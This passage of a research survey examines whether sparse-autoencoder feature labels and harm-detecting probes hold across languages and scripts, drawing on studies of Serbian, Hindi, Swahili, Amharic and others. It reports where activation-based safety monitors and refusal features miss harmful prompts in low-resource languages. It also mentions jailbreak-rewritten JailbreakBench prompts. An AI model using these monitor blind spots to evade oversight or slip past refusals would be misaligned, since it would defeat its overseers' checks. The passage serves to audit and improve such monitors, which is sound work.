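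Other suites did much worse at the same position, with Qwen-Scope scoring between 0.45 and 0.73 and Llama Scope between 0.26 and 0.55. The part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct has no feature, so it can't be labelled. Qian and Scherrer don't give these scores by language, so we can't tell from them whether SAEs fail to reconstruct more in Khmer than in English.

### The same language in Latin letters

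Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, asked whether the neurons and SAE features associated with a language depend on the language itself or on its script. They used software to convert text in languages such as Hindi, Russian and Chinese to Latin letters, and searched for these neurons and features separately in each version. If they depended on the language, the two searches should have found mostly the same ones.

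In most languages, the overlap between the two sets was below 0.3, where 1 would mean identical sets. The overlap with English was close to zero, so the model did not simply process Hindi in Latin letters as English. Even removing the accent marks from the Latin version changed a large part of the set. Scrambling the word order had much less effect, and the overlap was often above 0.7 in languages with distinctive scripts.

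Different scripts produce different tokens, so some separation at the start of the model is unavoidable. But in Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap between scripts stayed low in every layer for SAE features and peaked at only about 0.3 for neurons. Verma and colleagues found the same separation in Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. These larger models could translate the romanized text reasonably well, so a failure to understand it can't explain the low overlap.

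Verma and colleagues conclude that models process different scripts through separate internal spaces. Their results support this for language markers but don't establish it for concepts. Their search kept only SAE features that fired on at least 10% of tokens and 98% of examples, the same thresholds Andrylie and colleagues used, so it excluded features for particular topics. The larger models could translate romanized text, so its meaning must have reached the output, possibly through features that both scripts share and that this search would not have counted.

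When Verma and colleagues set the neurons associated only with native-script Hindi to their average activity on English text, Llama 3.2 1B began to write fluent English. Doing the same to neurons associated with both scripts had little effect. The script-specific neurons seem to control which language the model writes in, as expected of markers.

The fixed cut-offs may also exaggerate the separation. A feature that fired on 10.5% of tokens in one script and 9.5% in the other would drop out of the second set, although the two rates are close. Comparing the rates directly would avoid this problem.

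The romanized text is also partly artificial. Transliteration software follows fixed rules and would turn the Hindi for "heavy rain", भारी बारिश, into something like "bhārī bāriśa". A Hindi speaker using Latin letters would more likely type "bhari barish". The model has probably seen the second form much more often, so the experiment may overstate the difference for Hindi as people type it. In Chinese, romanization also removes information, because many characters share a pronunciation. Verma and colleagues used a dataset with more natural romanization for South Asian languages, but only as a supplement, because its sentences don't match across languages.

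Despite these limits, an auditor should not expect a feature labelled "Hindi text" to fire on Hindi in Latin letters. To find out whether a feature labelled "heavy rain" would fire, the auditor would have to test it on the same sentence in both scripts. Serbian suits this test better than romanized Hindi because both of its scripts are in everyday use.

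## Do labels hold when the same sentence changes language or script?

Karne has run the most direct test so far, using the two everyday scripts of Serbian. Software can convert a sentence from one script to the other without loss, so only the script changes. If a feature labelled "heavy rain" fires on only one version, the difference can't come from the meaning, the translation or the choice of words.

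### One sentence in four forms

Karne took 300 sentences from FLORES+, an extension of the FLORES-200 translation set, with about 100 each from news, educational and travel texts. Each sentence had four versions: the English, professional translations into Russian and Cyrillic Serbian, and a Latin-script Serbian version produced by software.

For each version, Karne added a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence of similar length in the same language and script, bringing the total to 3,600 texts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the English paraphrases and translated them into Serbian and Russian. Two native speakers per language checked whether each paraphrase kept the meaning and read naturally. They accepted 96.0% of the English paraphrases, 90.7% of the Russian and 70.7% of the Serbian, and corrected the rest, usually by changing one to three words. The main test uses the professional translations,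 so the rougher Serbian paraphrases matter less. Repeating the test with the paraphrases changed the Serbian results by only one to three percentage points.

Karne ran all the texts through Gemma-3-27B and used the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs to record which features fired at each text's last token. At layer 31, a text activated about 22 of the 16,384 features on average. Most of these active features fired well above their thresholds, so small fluctuations probably don't explain the results.

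### How many features the versions share

The first half of the study compares whole sets of features. If A and B are the sets that fire on two texts, their Jaccard overlap is

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two texts each activate 22 features and share 12, they activate 32 distinct features in total, so their overlap is 12/32, or about 0.38. The table gives Karne's averages over all layers. The last column converts each average into a number of shared features, assuming that every text activates 22.

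| Texts compared | What differs | Overlap | Shared features out of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin | Script | 0.73 | 19 |
| English and English paraphrase | Wording | 0.63 | 17 |
| Serbian Cyrillic and Russian | Language | 0.50 | 15 |
| English and Russian paraphrase | Script, language and wording | 0.39 | 12 |
| English and unrelated Russian sentence | All of these and the meaning | 0.13 | 5 |

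An English sentence and its Russian paraphrase have only their meaning in common, yet they share far more features than two unrelated sentences do. Their overlap reaches 0.57 in the lower-middle layers. This is good evidence that many features respond to content in more than one language.

Switching the script of a Serbian sentence also changes the features less than rewording an English sentence does. Karne's earlier and smaller study, *One Language, Two Scripts*, found a similar pattern, with an average overlap of 0.58 between scripts and 0.54 between Serbian paraphrases. The overlap between scripts rose from 0.50 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 0.65 in the largest. It was only 0.48 in Llama 3.1 8B, which Karne tested with different SAEs, so the figure of 0.73 doesn't hold for every model.

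### How often a labelled feature misses

An auditor who looks up "political leaders" relies on one feature, which may not work in Serbian even if the average overlap is high. The second half of the study therefore tests features one at a time.

Karne kept a feature for a given sentence only if it fired on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase, which suggests that it responds to the content. Neuronpedia supplied labels written by Claude Sonnet for four layers. Another Claude model sorted the labels, and Karne discarded the third or so that did not clearly describe content, most of which were about spelling, formatting or particular tokens. Each remaining pair of a feature and a sentence then went through four tests, on the English paraphrase, the Russian original and the two Serbian versions. For each version,

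miss rate = pairs in which the feature does not fire on that version / all pairs

At layer 53, the test covered 1,392 pairs involving 555 features. The feature failed to fire in about 360 pairs when the sentence was in Serbian Latin and in about 480 when it was in Serbian Cyrillic.

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian Latin | Serbian Cyrillic | Cyrillic rate ÷ Latin rate (95% interval) |
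|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 1.02 (0.91–1.12) |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 1.11 (1.01–1.20) |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 1.17 (1.09–1.26) |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 1.35 (1.23–1.48) |

Deeper in the model, features become more reliable on English paraphrases and less reliable on Serbian. At layer 16, they miss Serbian in Cyrillic and Latin script at indistinguishable rates, but by layer 53 they miss Cyrillic about a third more often than Latin. Karne's headline figure, that features miss Serbian up to four times as often as English, uses the Serbian average at layer 53 (30.1%). That average is about twice the rate for Russian.

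One feature that failed, number 3041 in layer 53, which Claude Sonnet labelled "political leaders", fired on the English, Russian and Serbian Latin versions of a sentence that begins "Hu encouraged developing countries to avoid the old path", but not on the Serbian Cyrillic version. Some features fail on the Latin version instead. A layer-40 feature labelled "diseases and conditions" fired on the Cyrillic version of a sentence about infectious diseases but not on the Latin one.

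Even in Cyrillic, the features detect far more than they would by chance. At layer 53, they did not activate on 34.6% of the Cyrillic translations, compared with 94% to 96% of unrelated sentences. At layer 16, the figure for unrelated sentences was only 77% to 78%, so some of the early features seem to activate on much text regardless of topic.

Karne repeated the test on two smaller models, using labels from Gemini Flash Lite. These are the results for the deepest layer tested in each model:

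| Model | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian Latin | Serbian Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 5.9% | 14.1% | 49.4% | 58.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 10.0% | 13.6% | 27.9% | 37.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 7.9% | 12.9% | 22.3% | 30.3% |

Larger models do much better than smaller ones on Serbian, but model size makes little difference on English and Russian. The figures for the smallest model are imprecise, with an interval of 44% to 74% for Cyrillic. Karne hasn't run the miss-rate test on any model outside the Gemma family.

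### A wrong label or an unstated limit

These misses could reflect two faults in the label. The label "political leaders" may describe the feature correctly but leave out that it works less well in Cyrillic. Or the label may be wrong about what makes the feature fire. If the feature fires on an English sentence that doesn't mention political leaders, it isn't failing to detect them when it doesn't fire on the Serbian translation.

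To find out which was more common, Karne inspected 60 misses by hand. In 92% of them, the label at least partly described the feature's strongest examples. But the labelled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the missed sentences, and clearly present in 42%. For instance, a feature labelled "emergency preparedness" missed the Cyrillic version of a sentence about negotiators and prisoners whose demands were unclear. That sentence has little to do with preparing for emergencies, so it is harder to explain why the feature fired on the English version than why it missed the Cyrillic one.

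So about two in five of the inspected misses point to an inaccurate or incomplete label rather than an unstated limit. This estimate is rough because Karne made all the judgments alone, knowing which script the feature had missed, and because the 95% interval for the 58% figure is wide, from 46% to 70%.

It would be tempting to multiply the miss rate of 34.6% by 0.58 and conclude that features miss about 20% of the Cyrillic sentences that contain their concept. That would be a mistake, because some of the sentences on which the feature did fire may not contain the concept either. Suppose 80% of those sentences contain it. The miss rate among sentences that contain the concept would then be

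(0.346 × 0.58) / (0.346 × 0.58 + 0.654 × 0.80) ≈ 0.28

The 80% is invented, since Karne inspected only misses. Checking a sample of successful cases in the same way would give a real figure.

The wording of the labels also has little effect on the miss rates. Labels only determine which features stay in the test, and when Karne kept every feature, the ratio of miss rates between the scripts stayed about the same. At layer 53, the ratio was 1.36 with Gemini's labels and 1.35 with Claude's. The miss rates therefore measure how consistently features fire, and the study's only direct evidence on whether the labels are right comes from the 60 hand checks.

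### How the design affects the gap

The way Karne chose features makes the gap between languages look larger than it is. Every feature had already fired on the English original and the Russian paraphrase, so the English paraphrase and the Russian original were each rewordings of a sentence known to activate it. Serbian had no such advantage. Karne acknowledges this and treats the differences between languages as upper bounds. Choosing features that fire on English and Serbian and then testing them on Russian would show how much of the gap remains.

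The comparison between the Serbian scripts is more trustworthy because the selection used no Serbian text in either script. If sharing an alphabet with a selection text helped, the Russian paraphrase should have favoured Serbian Cyrillic at least as much as the English original favoured Serbian Latin. But features still missed Serbian Cyrillic more often than Serbian Latin.

The selection also excluded features that fire only on Serbian. The model might have a separate feature for political leaders in Serbian text, or it might activate a more general one, such as "politics", when the specific feature doesn't fire. Karne raises the second possibility but hasn't tested it. In either case, the model would still represent something about the topic, so a miss by feature 3041 would not mean that the model had failed to understand the sentence, but an auditor who watched only that feature would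 not detect the topic.

Another limitation is that Karne read the features only at the last token. FLORES+ sentences normally end with a full stop, so the test mostly measures whether a feature is still active at the full stop. A feature could fire on the Serbian word for "president" in the middle of a sentence and be inactive by the end. A monitor that read every token would catch it, so Karne's miss rates may overstate how often such a monitor would miss a feature.

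Features at such positions can also respond more to structure than to topic. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined features that several languages share just before a model answers, and many of them fired on full stops and colons. Punctuation can't explain most of Karne's results for the deeper layers, because the unrelated sentences also end in full stops and the features rarely fired on them. Karne tried combining the activations from all tokens instead, but this separated related sentences from unrelated ones less cleanly.

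### Whether scarce training text is the cause

Miss rates rise from English to Russian, Serbian Latin and Serbian Cyrillic, and Karne suggests that the amount of training text in each form falls in the same order. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on a correlation across four forms of text, and other properties put them in the same order. One is how finely Gemma's tokenizer splits them:

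| Form | Tokens per word | Miss rate at layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.24 | 7.3% |
| Russian | 1.88 | 15.4% |
| Serbian Latin | 1.98 | 25.6% |
| Serbian Cyrillic | 2.26 | 34.6% |

Karne checked whether tokenization affected the overlap between the Serbian scripts. The difference in token count explained only about 3% of the variation in overlap between sentences. But Karne did not run the same check on the miss rates, so splitting Cyrillic into more tokens could still partly explain why features miss it more often. Sorting the missed sentences by token count would be an easy way to find out.

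The training-text explanation also depends on Cyrillic being rarer than Latin in Serbian training data. The only evidence that it is comes from the domain registry's 2016 estimate, and *One Language, Two Scripts* assumed that the two scripts were about equally common. Subject matter is a less likely cause, because features missed Cyrillic more often than Latin in every topic group, by 14% to 23%.

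A stronger test would use a model whose training data is public, so that researchers could count how often each language and script appears. They could also train otherwise identical models on different proportions of Cyrillic and Latin Serbian. If training text is the cause, a model trained on more Cyrillic should miss it less often.

Serbian has far more text online than Khmer or Tigrinya, and it is closely related to Russian, which has plenty. Features may well miss Khmer and Tigrinya more often, but nobody seems to have run the test used for Serbian on them.

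### Why another study found little overlap between scripts

Karne found a feature overlap of 0.73 between Serbian scripts, but Verma and colleagues usually found overlaps below 0.3 when they converted other languages to Latin letters. Most of the difference is probably because Karne counted every feature that fired, while Verma and colleagues counted only those that mark a language or a small group of languages.

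An invented example shows how both results can be true of the same model. Suppose 22 features fire on a Serbian sentence in Cyrillic. Three of them mark Cyrillic Serbian, and the other 19 respond to the content or to the structure of the sentence. In Latin script, the same 19 fire along with three different markers:

overlap of all features = 19 / (19 + 3 + 3) = 0.76

overlap of the markers = 0 / 6 = 0

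The first figure is close to Karne's, and the second is even lower than what Verma and colleagues found.

The texts also differ. The model has probably seen plenty of Serbian in both alphabets, but the partly artificial romanized text that Verma and colleagues used may be unfamiliar enough to activate different features.

Reading the last token probably raises Karne's figure too, because a full stop is the same character in both scripts. But it can't account for all of the overlap, because unrelated Serbian sentences in different scripts overlapped by only 0.28 in *One Language, Two Scripts*, which also used the last token. Verma and colleagues counted activity over all tokens, most of which change with the script.

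They also studied different SAEs, trained on the output of one part of each layer rather than on the residual stream. They did not include Serbian, so there is no direct comparison. Applying their selection method to Karne's sentences would provide one. If this account is right, the markers would change almost completely between the two Serbian scripts while most other features stayed the same.

### A refusal feature that may reverse its meaning

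A feature could also fire in two languages but predict opposite outcomes. A small exploratory experiment on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B found a possible case. The experimenter translated 200 entries from JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, into Japanese, Dutch and Spanish. Each entry had a plain version and one rewritten to get around the model's safeguards. The model wrote 30 tokens in reply to each prompt, and GPT-4o mini judged whether the reply was a refusal.

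The experimenter then fitted a simple model for each SAE feature in each language:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α + βz

Here p is the probability of a refusal, z is the feature's activation in standard deviations from its average, and α is a constant. If β is positive, the feature is more active when the model refuses. For feature 14018, β was 0.98 in English and −0.79 in Japanese, so an increase of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of refusal by about 2.7 in English and by about 0.46 in Japanese. Someone who labelled this feature "refusal" from English examples would wrongly expect higher activation to mean more refusals in Japanese.

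There are good reasons to doubt that the feature really reversed. A Japanese reply that opens with a polite preamble may not reach the refusal within thirty tokens. GPT-4o mini could then count a refusal as compliance, and such errors could weaken or even reverse the measured relationship. Nobody checked the translations. The write-up is also inconsistent about the feature's location, placing it in the final layer in one passage and in layer 12 in another.

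The number of features tested is a bigger problem. The SAE has about 16,000 features, and the experimenter counted one as linked to refusal in English if its p-value was below 0.05. Among 1,000 features with no real link to refusal, about 50 would pass that test by chance. The experiment found dozens that passed in English, and most of them no longer predicted refusal in the other languages, as would be expected if they had passed by chance. The same thing happened when the experimenter started from features that predicted refusal in Japanese, Dutch or Spanish, which also fits this explanation.

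The reversal of feature 14018 is harder to dismiss, because the negative relationship in Japanese was statistically stronger than the positive one in English. But it is the most striking example from a comparison of many features in several languages, so an extreme result is less surprising. Even if the reversal is real, it would be weak evidence about low-resource languages, since Japanese, Dutch and Spanish all have plenty of text online. The experimenter chose them because the model was too small to give a reliable signal in rarer languages.

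### Larger studies of related features

No one seems to have published a replication of the sign change. In the nearest work, *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) studied three chat models with seven to nine billion parameters in eight languages. They gave each model thousands of risky questions about technology and had language models judge whether its replies were harmful. For each language, they then found the five features that best predicted harmful replies and the five that best predicted harmless ones.

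In the last third of the layers, the English lists overlapped less with those of other languages than any other language's lists did. Two five-feature lists that share one feature have a Jaccard overlap of 1/9, or 0.11. The overlap between English and any other language was at most 0.033 in Llama 3.1 and 0.042 in Gemma 2, so the lists usually had no feature in common. It was at most 0.125 in Qwen2.5, where the Indonesian and Vietnamese lists for harmless replies had an overlap of 0.60 and typically shared three or four of their five features.

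An auditor who picked the best English features for predicting harmful replies would therefore have picked few, if any, of the best ones for Hindi. The English features might still be useful in Hindi, because even a feature that ranked sixth there would count as missing. The study doesn't report whether any feature predicts harm in one language and safety in another, so it neither confirms nor refutes the sign change. The instability may be limited to individual features, since *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) found that one refusal direction taken from English worked in every language tested.

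Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, looked for features that fire when a model is about to translate, using four combinations of source, target and instruction language. In both Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 4B, 22 features appeared in all four combinations. To test what these features do, the researchers doubled each one's activation or set it to zero, and measured the effect on translation quality with COMET, an automatic score.

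Only one feature in each model behaved as expected. In Gemma 2, doubling feature 5717 in layer 10 improved translations in all 23 language combinations tested, by 1.0 to 7.5 points, and setting it to zero made them worse. Most other features had small effects, and some had effects that changed direction. Doubling feature 14186 in layer 25 raised the score for translation from English into Chinese by 1.7 points but lowered it by 5.7 for Chinese into English. The instruction language and the translation task both changed between those two tests, so the reversal can't be attributed to language alone.

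This matters for tests like Karne's, which record only whether a feature fires. They can show an auditor that a feature doesn't fire on a translated sentence, but when it does fire, they can't show whether it has the same effect on the model's output as it does in English. Feature 5717 is more encouraging. Its SAE was trained mostly on English text, yet the feature had the same effect when neither the instruction nor the translation involved English.

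## Do harm detectors trained on English work in low-resource languages?

When a labelled feature fails to fire on a Serbian sentence, as many did in Karne's tests, the model may still represent the meaning elsewhere. A probe can help show whether it does. A probe is a simple classifier that learns from a model's activations to tell two groups of texts apart, such as harmful and harmless requests. It doesn't need an SAE, an explainer or feature labels. If a probe trained on English requests can also sort Swahili ones, the Swahili activations must contain something that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

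If a probe trained on English fails to detect harm in Swahili, the model may not represent harm in Swahili at all, or it may represent harm along a different direction from the one the probe learned. To tell these apart, researchers would have to train a probe on Swahili.

Language models refuse harmful requests less often in low-resource languages than in English. In 2026, researchers disagreed about whether the models fail to recognise the harm or recognise it but don't refuse. An auditor needs to know which, because a monitor that reads activations can detect harm only if the activations encode it.

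The usual measure of a harm detector is its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so a detector can have a high AUROC and still miss every harmful prompt if its alarm threshold is set too high.

### Harm scores that fall but stay in order

In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested three chat models with seven to nine billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1) in 23 languages. They called a language low-resource if it made up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl. Six languages met this definition (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba). The ten high-resource languages each made up more than 1%. The prompts came from PolyRefuse, a multilingual set of harmful and harmless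 requests, which they extended with Google Translate.

On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in the high-resource languages and 43.9% in the low-resource ones. The other replies didn't necessarily give harmful help, because GPT-4o mini, which judged the replies, was instructed to count garbled or irrelevant text as a failure to refuse.

To look for harm in the activations, Aziz and colleagues used a difference of averages:

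v = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

s(x) = h(x) · v

Here h(x) is the activation vector at the last token of prompt x, in one layer of the model. The two μ terms are the average activation vectors for harmful and harmless prompts in the ten high-resource languages. The harm score s(x) measures how far a prompt's activation vector lies in the direction from the harmless average to the harmful one.

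The same direction had an AUROC above 0.85 in most of the other 13 languages, and even the weakest results for low-resource languages were far above chance. In several cases, the score separated harmful prompts from harmless ones well, although the model refused few of the harmful ones. The models' activations therefore contained some information about harm that their behaviour didn't reflect.

Harmful prompts scored lower in the low-resource languages, so a threshold chosen on high-resource text would miss many of them. Aziz and colleagues therefore reset the threshold with a few examples from each language. One or two harmful and harmless examples often improved the classification. With a somewhat larger classifier, examples from one low-resource language worked almost as well in another for Gemma. Its average F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, was 0.912 within a language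 and 0.908 across languages. For Llama, the score fell from 0.804 to 0.628, so a single reset won't work everywhere.

The group also used the classifier to strengthen the harm signal whenever it judged a prompt harmful. Refusals of harmful prompts in the low-resource languages rose to 67.2%. The harmful prompts that the models still didn't refuse split very differently between models:

| Model | Classifier missed the harm | Classifier detected it, but the model still didn't refuse |
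|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.2% | 67.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.7% | 50.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93.7% | 6.3% |

The phrase "action failures" in the paper's title describes Qwen's remaining errors fairly well. Gemma's were nearly all detection errors, although a miss by this particular classifier doesn't prove that Gemma had no information about the harm.

### How much of the English signal remains

Two months later, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, a study of Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected machine translations of risky questions, then rewrote each one to sound natural in their own community.

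For each language, the group subtracted the average activation of safe prompts from that of harmful prompts. They compared the result, r_ℓ, with the English equivalent, r_en:

share of English signal retained = (r_en · r_ℓ) / (r_en · r_en)

A value of 100% would mean that harmful and safe prompts are as far apart along the English direction as they are in English. At 0%, the two averages don't differ in that direction. A negative value puts the harmful prompts, on average, on the safe side. For the literal translations, the shares at layer 16 were:

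| Language | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twi | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |
| Hausa | −0.6% | −1.6% | 1.0% |
| Amharic | 2.1% | −7.4% | −1.2% |
| Swahili | −7.4% | 27.3% | −1.1% |

Only Swahili in Llama kept more than 10%. Figures for the rewritten versions were within about three percentage points of the originals. Oppong and colleagues conclude that English safety training barely transfers to these languages.

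### How a weak signal can still separate prompts

A small retained share and a high AUROC can occur together. Suppose harmless prompts have an average harm score of 0 in two languages. Harmful prompts average 10 in English but only 1 in the other language, and in every group the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3. For two bell curves with the same spread σ and averages a distance d apart,

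AUROC = Φ(d / (σ√2))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With d = 1 and σ = 0.3, this gives Φ(2.36), or about 0.99.

| | English | Other language |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between harmful and harmless averages | 10 | 1 |
| Share of English signal retained | 100% | 10% |
| AUROC | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Harmful prompts above a threshold of 5 | Practically all | Practically none |
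| Harmful prompts above a threshold of 0.5 | Practically all | 95% |

A threshold of 5, halfway between the English averages, would be a natural choice for someone with only English data. In the other language, it is more than 13 standard deviations above the average for harmful prompts. Lowering it to 0.5 would catch 95% of the harmful prompts in that language and flag only 5% of the harmless ones. Aziz and colleagues corrected this kind of shift with a few examples.

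Whether a detector would work depends on the spread as well as the share retained. If the spread were 3 instead of 0.3, the AUROC would still be 0.99 in English but only 0.59 in the other language, with the same 10% retained.

This arithmetic also can't explain the negative shares, which make up half the table. If harmful prompts score lower than harmless ones on average, and the scores follow similar bell curves, the AUROC falls below 0.5 and no threshold will help. Oppong and colleagues found negative shares for Amharic and Swahili in Qwen2.5 7B. But Aziz and colleagues tested the same languages and model at neighbouring layers and found that harm scores worked far better than chance.

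The choice of safe prompts probably explains much of this conflict. PolyRefuse uses the same harmless requests in every language. Oppong and colleagues took theirs from one dataset for English, another for Twi, a third for Amharic, and a fourth for Hausa and Swahili. The Twi safe text came from a collection of translated sentences. The difference between harmful and safe averages could therefore reflect differences in style and subject between the datasets, which would vary by language. The literal and rewritten prompts may also have given almost the same direction (a cosine similarity of 0.95 or more) partly because the same safe average was subtracted from both.

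The paper's examples of model replies are more persuasive evidence of a comprehension problem. Qwen answered one Twi question in French, apparently mistaking it for Wolof, and Mistral produced strings in Amharic script that aren't words. The paper cites a Swahili reply from Mistral as a case where the model clearly understood a harmful request and complied, but the note beside that example describes failed or limited understanding of the Swahili. When a model handles a language this badly, it is hard to tell a failure to recognise harm from a failure to act on that recognition.

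### Harmless requests that sound harmful

High AUROC scores are also less impressive if the harmless prompts are easy to spot. PolyRefuse takes its harmless prompts from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, so a detector could do well by separating dangerous topics from ordinary ones. A hard negative is a harmless request worded to resemble a harmful one. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) includes 250 such prompts, written to find models that refuse too much. One asks about killing a Python process, which means stopping a computer program.

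*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) showed how much this matters even in English. In five models, probes trained on broad harmful and harmless collections had an AUROC of at least 0.996 on similar data, but only 0.70 to 0.86 on 70 pairs of requests, each with a harmful and a harmless request on the same topic. With their original thresholds, the probes still caught at least 94% of the harmful requests, but they also blocked between 69% and 99% of the harmless ones. Training on matched pairs restored the distinction in all three models that Schwarz retested, so those models did represent the difference, but the original probes had not learned to use it.

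Balani and Panda ran the multilingual version of this test on Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B. In the easy condition, they combined harmful prompts from AdvBench, a standard test set, with Alpaca instructions. In the hard condition, both kinds of prompt came from XSTest. They trained a probe on English activations in each condition and applied it to machine translations into nine languages. The table gives the AUROC:

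| Language | Easy, Qwen2.5 | Hard, Qwen2.5 | Hard, Aya Expanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| Spanish | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.992 |
| Vietnamese | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.990 |
| Mandarin | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.974 |
| Arabic | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.965 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.767 |
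| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.547 |

The probes work almost perfectly in every language in the easy condition, much as Aziz and colleagues found. In the hard condition, they remain excellent in French and Spanish but perform much worse in Telugu and Swahili. Their performance in Amharic is close to chance, and the 95% interval for Qwen (0.496 to 0.601) includes 0.5.

The invented scores show why this challenges the claim that the representation of harm is intact. Suppose the gap of 1 in the second language has two parts, 0.66 because harmful prompts concern dangerous topics and 0.34 because they ask for something harmful. Ordinary harmless prompts differ in both respects, and the AUROC is 0.99. Hard negatives share the dangerous topic, so only the 0.34 remains:

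AUROC = Φ(0.34 / (0.3√2)) ≈ 0.79

This is about the level in Telugu and Swahili. The best threshold, halfway between the averages, would catch about 71% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flag about 29% of the harmless ones. Moving it would reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other.

Two details suggest that the easy test depended on superficial clues. A classifier that used only prompt length had an AUROC of 0.69 in the easy condition and 0.53 in the hard one. In Aya, the English probe did best at layer 3 of 32 with easy negatives and at layer 20 with hard ones. Busigin and Pinter found that models are often still assembling words from their pieces in such early layers, so a probe at layer 3 probably responds mainly to vocabulary.

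Still, Aziz and colleagues have good evidence for their narrower claim that a complete lack of information about harm can't explain many of the failures. Balani and Panda acknowledge that even a crude signal about topic can improve refusals after the threshold is reset. But this would disadvantage people with legitimate questions, since someone who asked in Swahili how to recognise a scam might get the same response as someone who wanted to run one.

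### An error in the account of XSTest

According to Röttger and colleagues, the 200 harmful XSTest prompts that Balani and Panda used are clearly unsafe. Röttger and colleagues made most of them by changing a few words of a safe prompt, as in "kill a person" instead of "kill a Python process". Balani and Panda wrongly describe them as "safe requests deliberately written to resemble unsafe ones", a description that fits XSTest's 250 safe prompts instead.

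The mistake is probably only in the description. The only XSTest set with 200 prompts is the unsafe one, and a probe would be unlikely to score 0.997 at detecting harm in English if both groups were harmless. The released labels would confirm this.

A more serious problem is that the harmful prompts also changed between the two conditions. AdvBench consists mostly of commands and XSTest of questions, although Balani and Panda say that the conditions differ only in how closely wording tracks meaning. Some of the fall in AUROC could therefore come from the new harmful prompts rather than from the hard negatives. Replacing only the harmless prompts would separate the two effects.

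The test prompts in each language were also translations of the English prompts used to train the probe. If the model's activations for a French prompt are close to those for the English original, the probe may do better because it was trained on that original. This would help less in Amharic, where the activations are probably further from the English ones. The gap between languages could therefore look wider than it would on new prompts.

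### Whether translation could explain the gap

All the non-English prompts came from a small translation model with 600 million parameters, and poor translations could worsen any detector's performance. Balani and Panda checked the translations by translating them back into English and comparing the results with the original prompts using chrF, which scores the overlap between character sequences from 0 to 100.

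| Language | chrF | Fall in AUROC from easy to hard, Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Telugu | 68.6 | 0.208 |
| Arabic | 67.7 | 0.039 |
| Vietnamese | 67.6 | 0.019 |
| Mandarin | 62.4 | 0.035 |
| Swahili | 61.9 | 0.204 |
| Amharic | 55.5 | 0.416 |

Telugu has about the same chrF translation score as Arabic and Vietnamese, but its fall is five to ten times as large. Mandarin and Swahili also have similar scores but very different falls. Only Amharic's score is clearly worse than the others'.

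Across all nine languages, the link between resource level and the fall in AUROC remained after controlling for chrF, with a partial correlation of about 0.7 in both models. The published p-values, 0.038 and 0.032, match a calculation that ignores the control variable. Correcting for it gives about 0.056 and 0.049, so the statistical evidence is borderline. The comparison of individual languages is more convincing.

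But chrF is a poor measure of translation quality for hard negatives, because their meaning may depend on one word. Wang and Hu (2026), in *When Opposite Premises Translate Identically*, studied how often machine translation loses such a word. They took short English statements, reversed each by adding or removing a "not", and translated both versions. If the two translations were identical, at least one had to be wrong. The translations were identical for 63 to 113 of 710 pairs in Swahili, depending on the translator, compared with at most five in Spanish. Two of the three translators were larger models from the family that Balani and Panda used.

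Some automatic checks caught these errors far better than others. For the translator with 113 identical pairs, a check that compared the English and the Swahili for overall similarity accepted both versions in 78 pairs. A check that translated the Swahili back into English and tested whether the meaning still followed accepted both in only three. Wang and Hu didn't test chrF, but it counts matching characters rather than testing meaning, and losing a "not" changes very few characters.

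The possible effect on the Swahili result can be estimated. If a translator turns a share e of the harmful prompts into harmless ones, a detector with a true AUROC of A will appear to have

(1 − e) × A + e × 0.5

If translation errors removed the harmful meaning from 16% of the harmful prompts, the highest error rate Wang and Hu found (113 in 710), a true AUROC of 0.997 would be measured as 0.92. The measured value was 0.786, so errors at this rate would account for a little over a third of the shortfall. Explaining all of it would require 42% of the harmful prompts to lose their harmful meaning. That seems unlikely, although the smaller translator may have made other errors that a test for identical outputs would miss. Wang and Hu's rate may also be too high for ordinary questions, because the statements they used were unusual and many contained terms joined by underscores.

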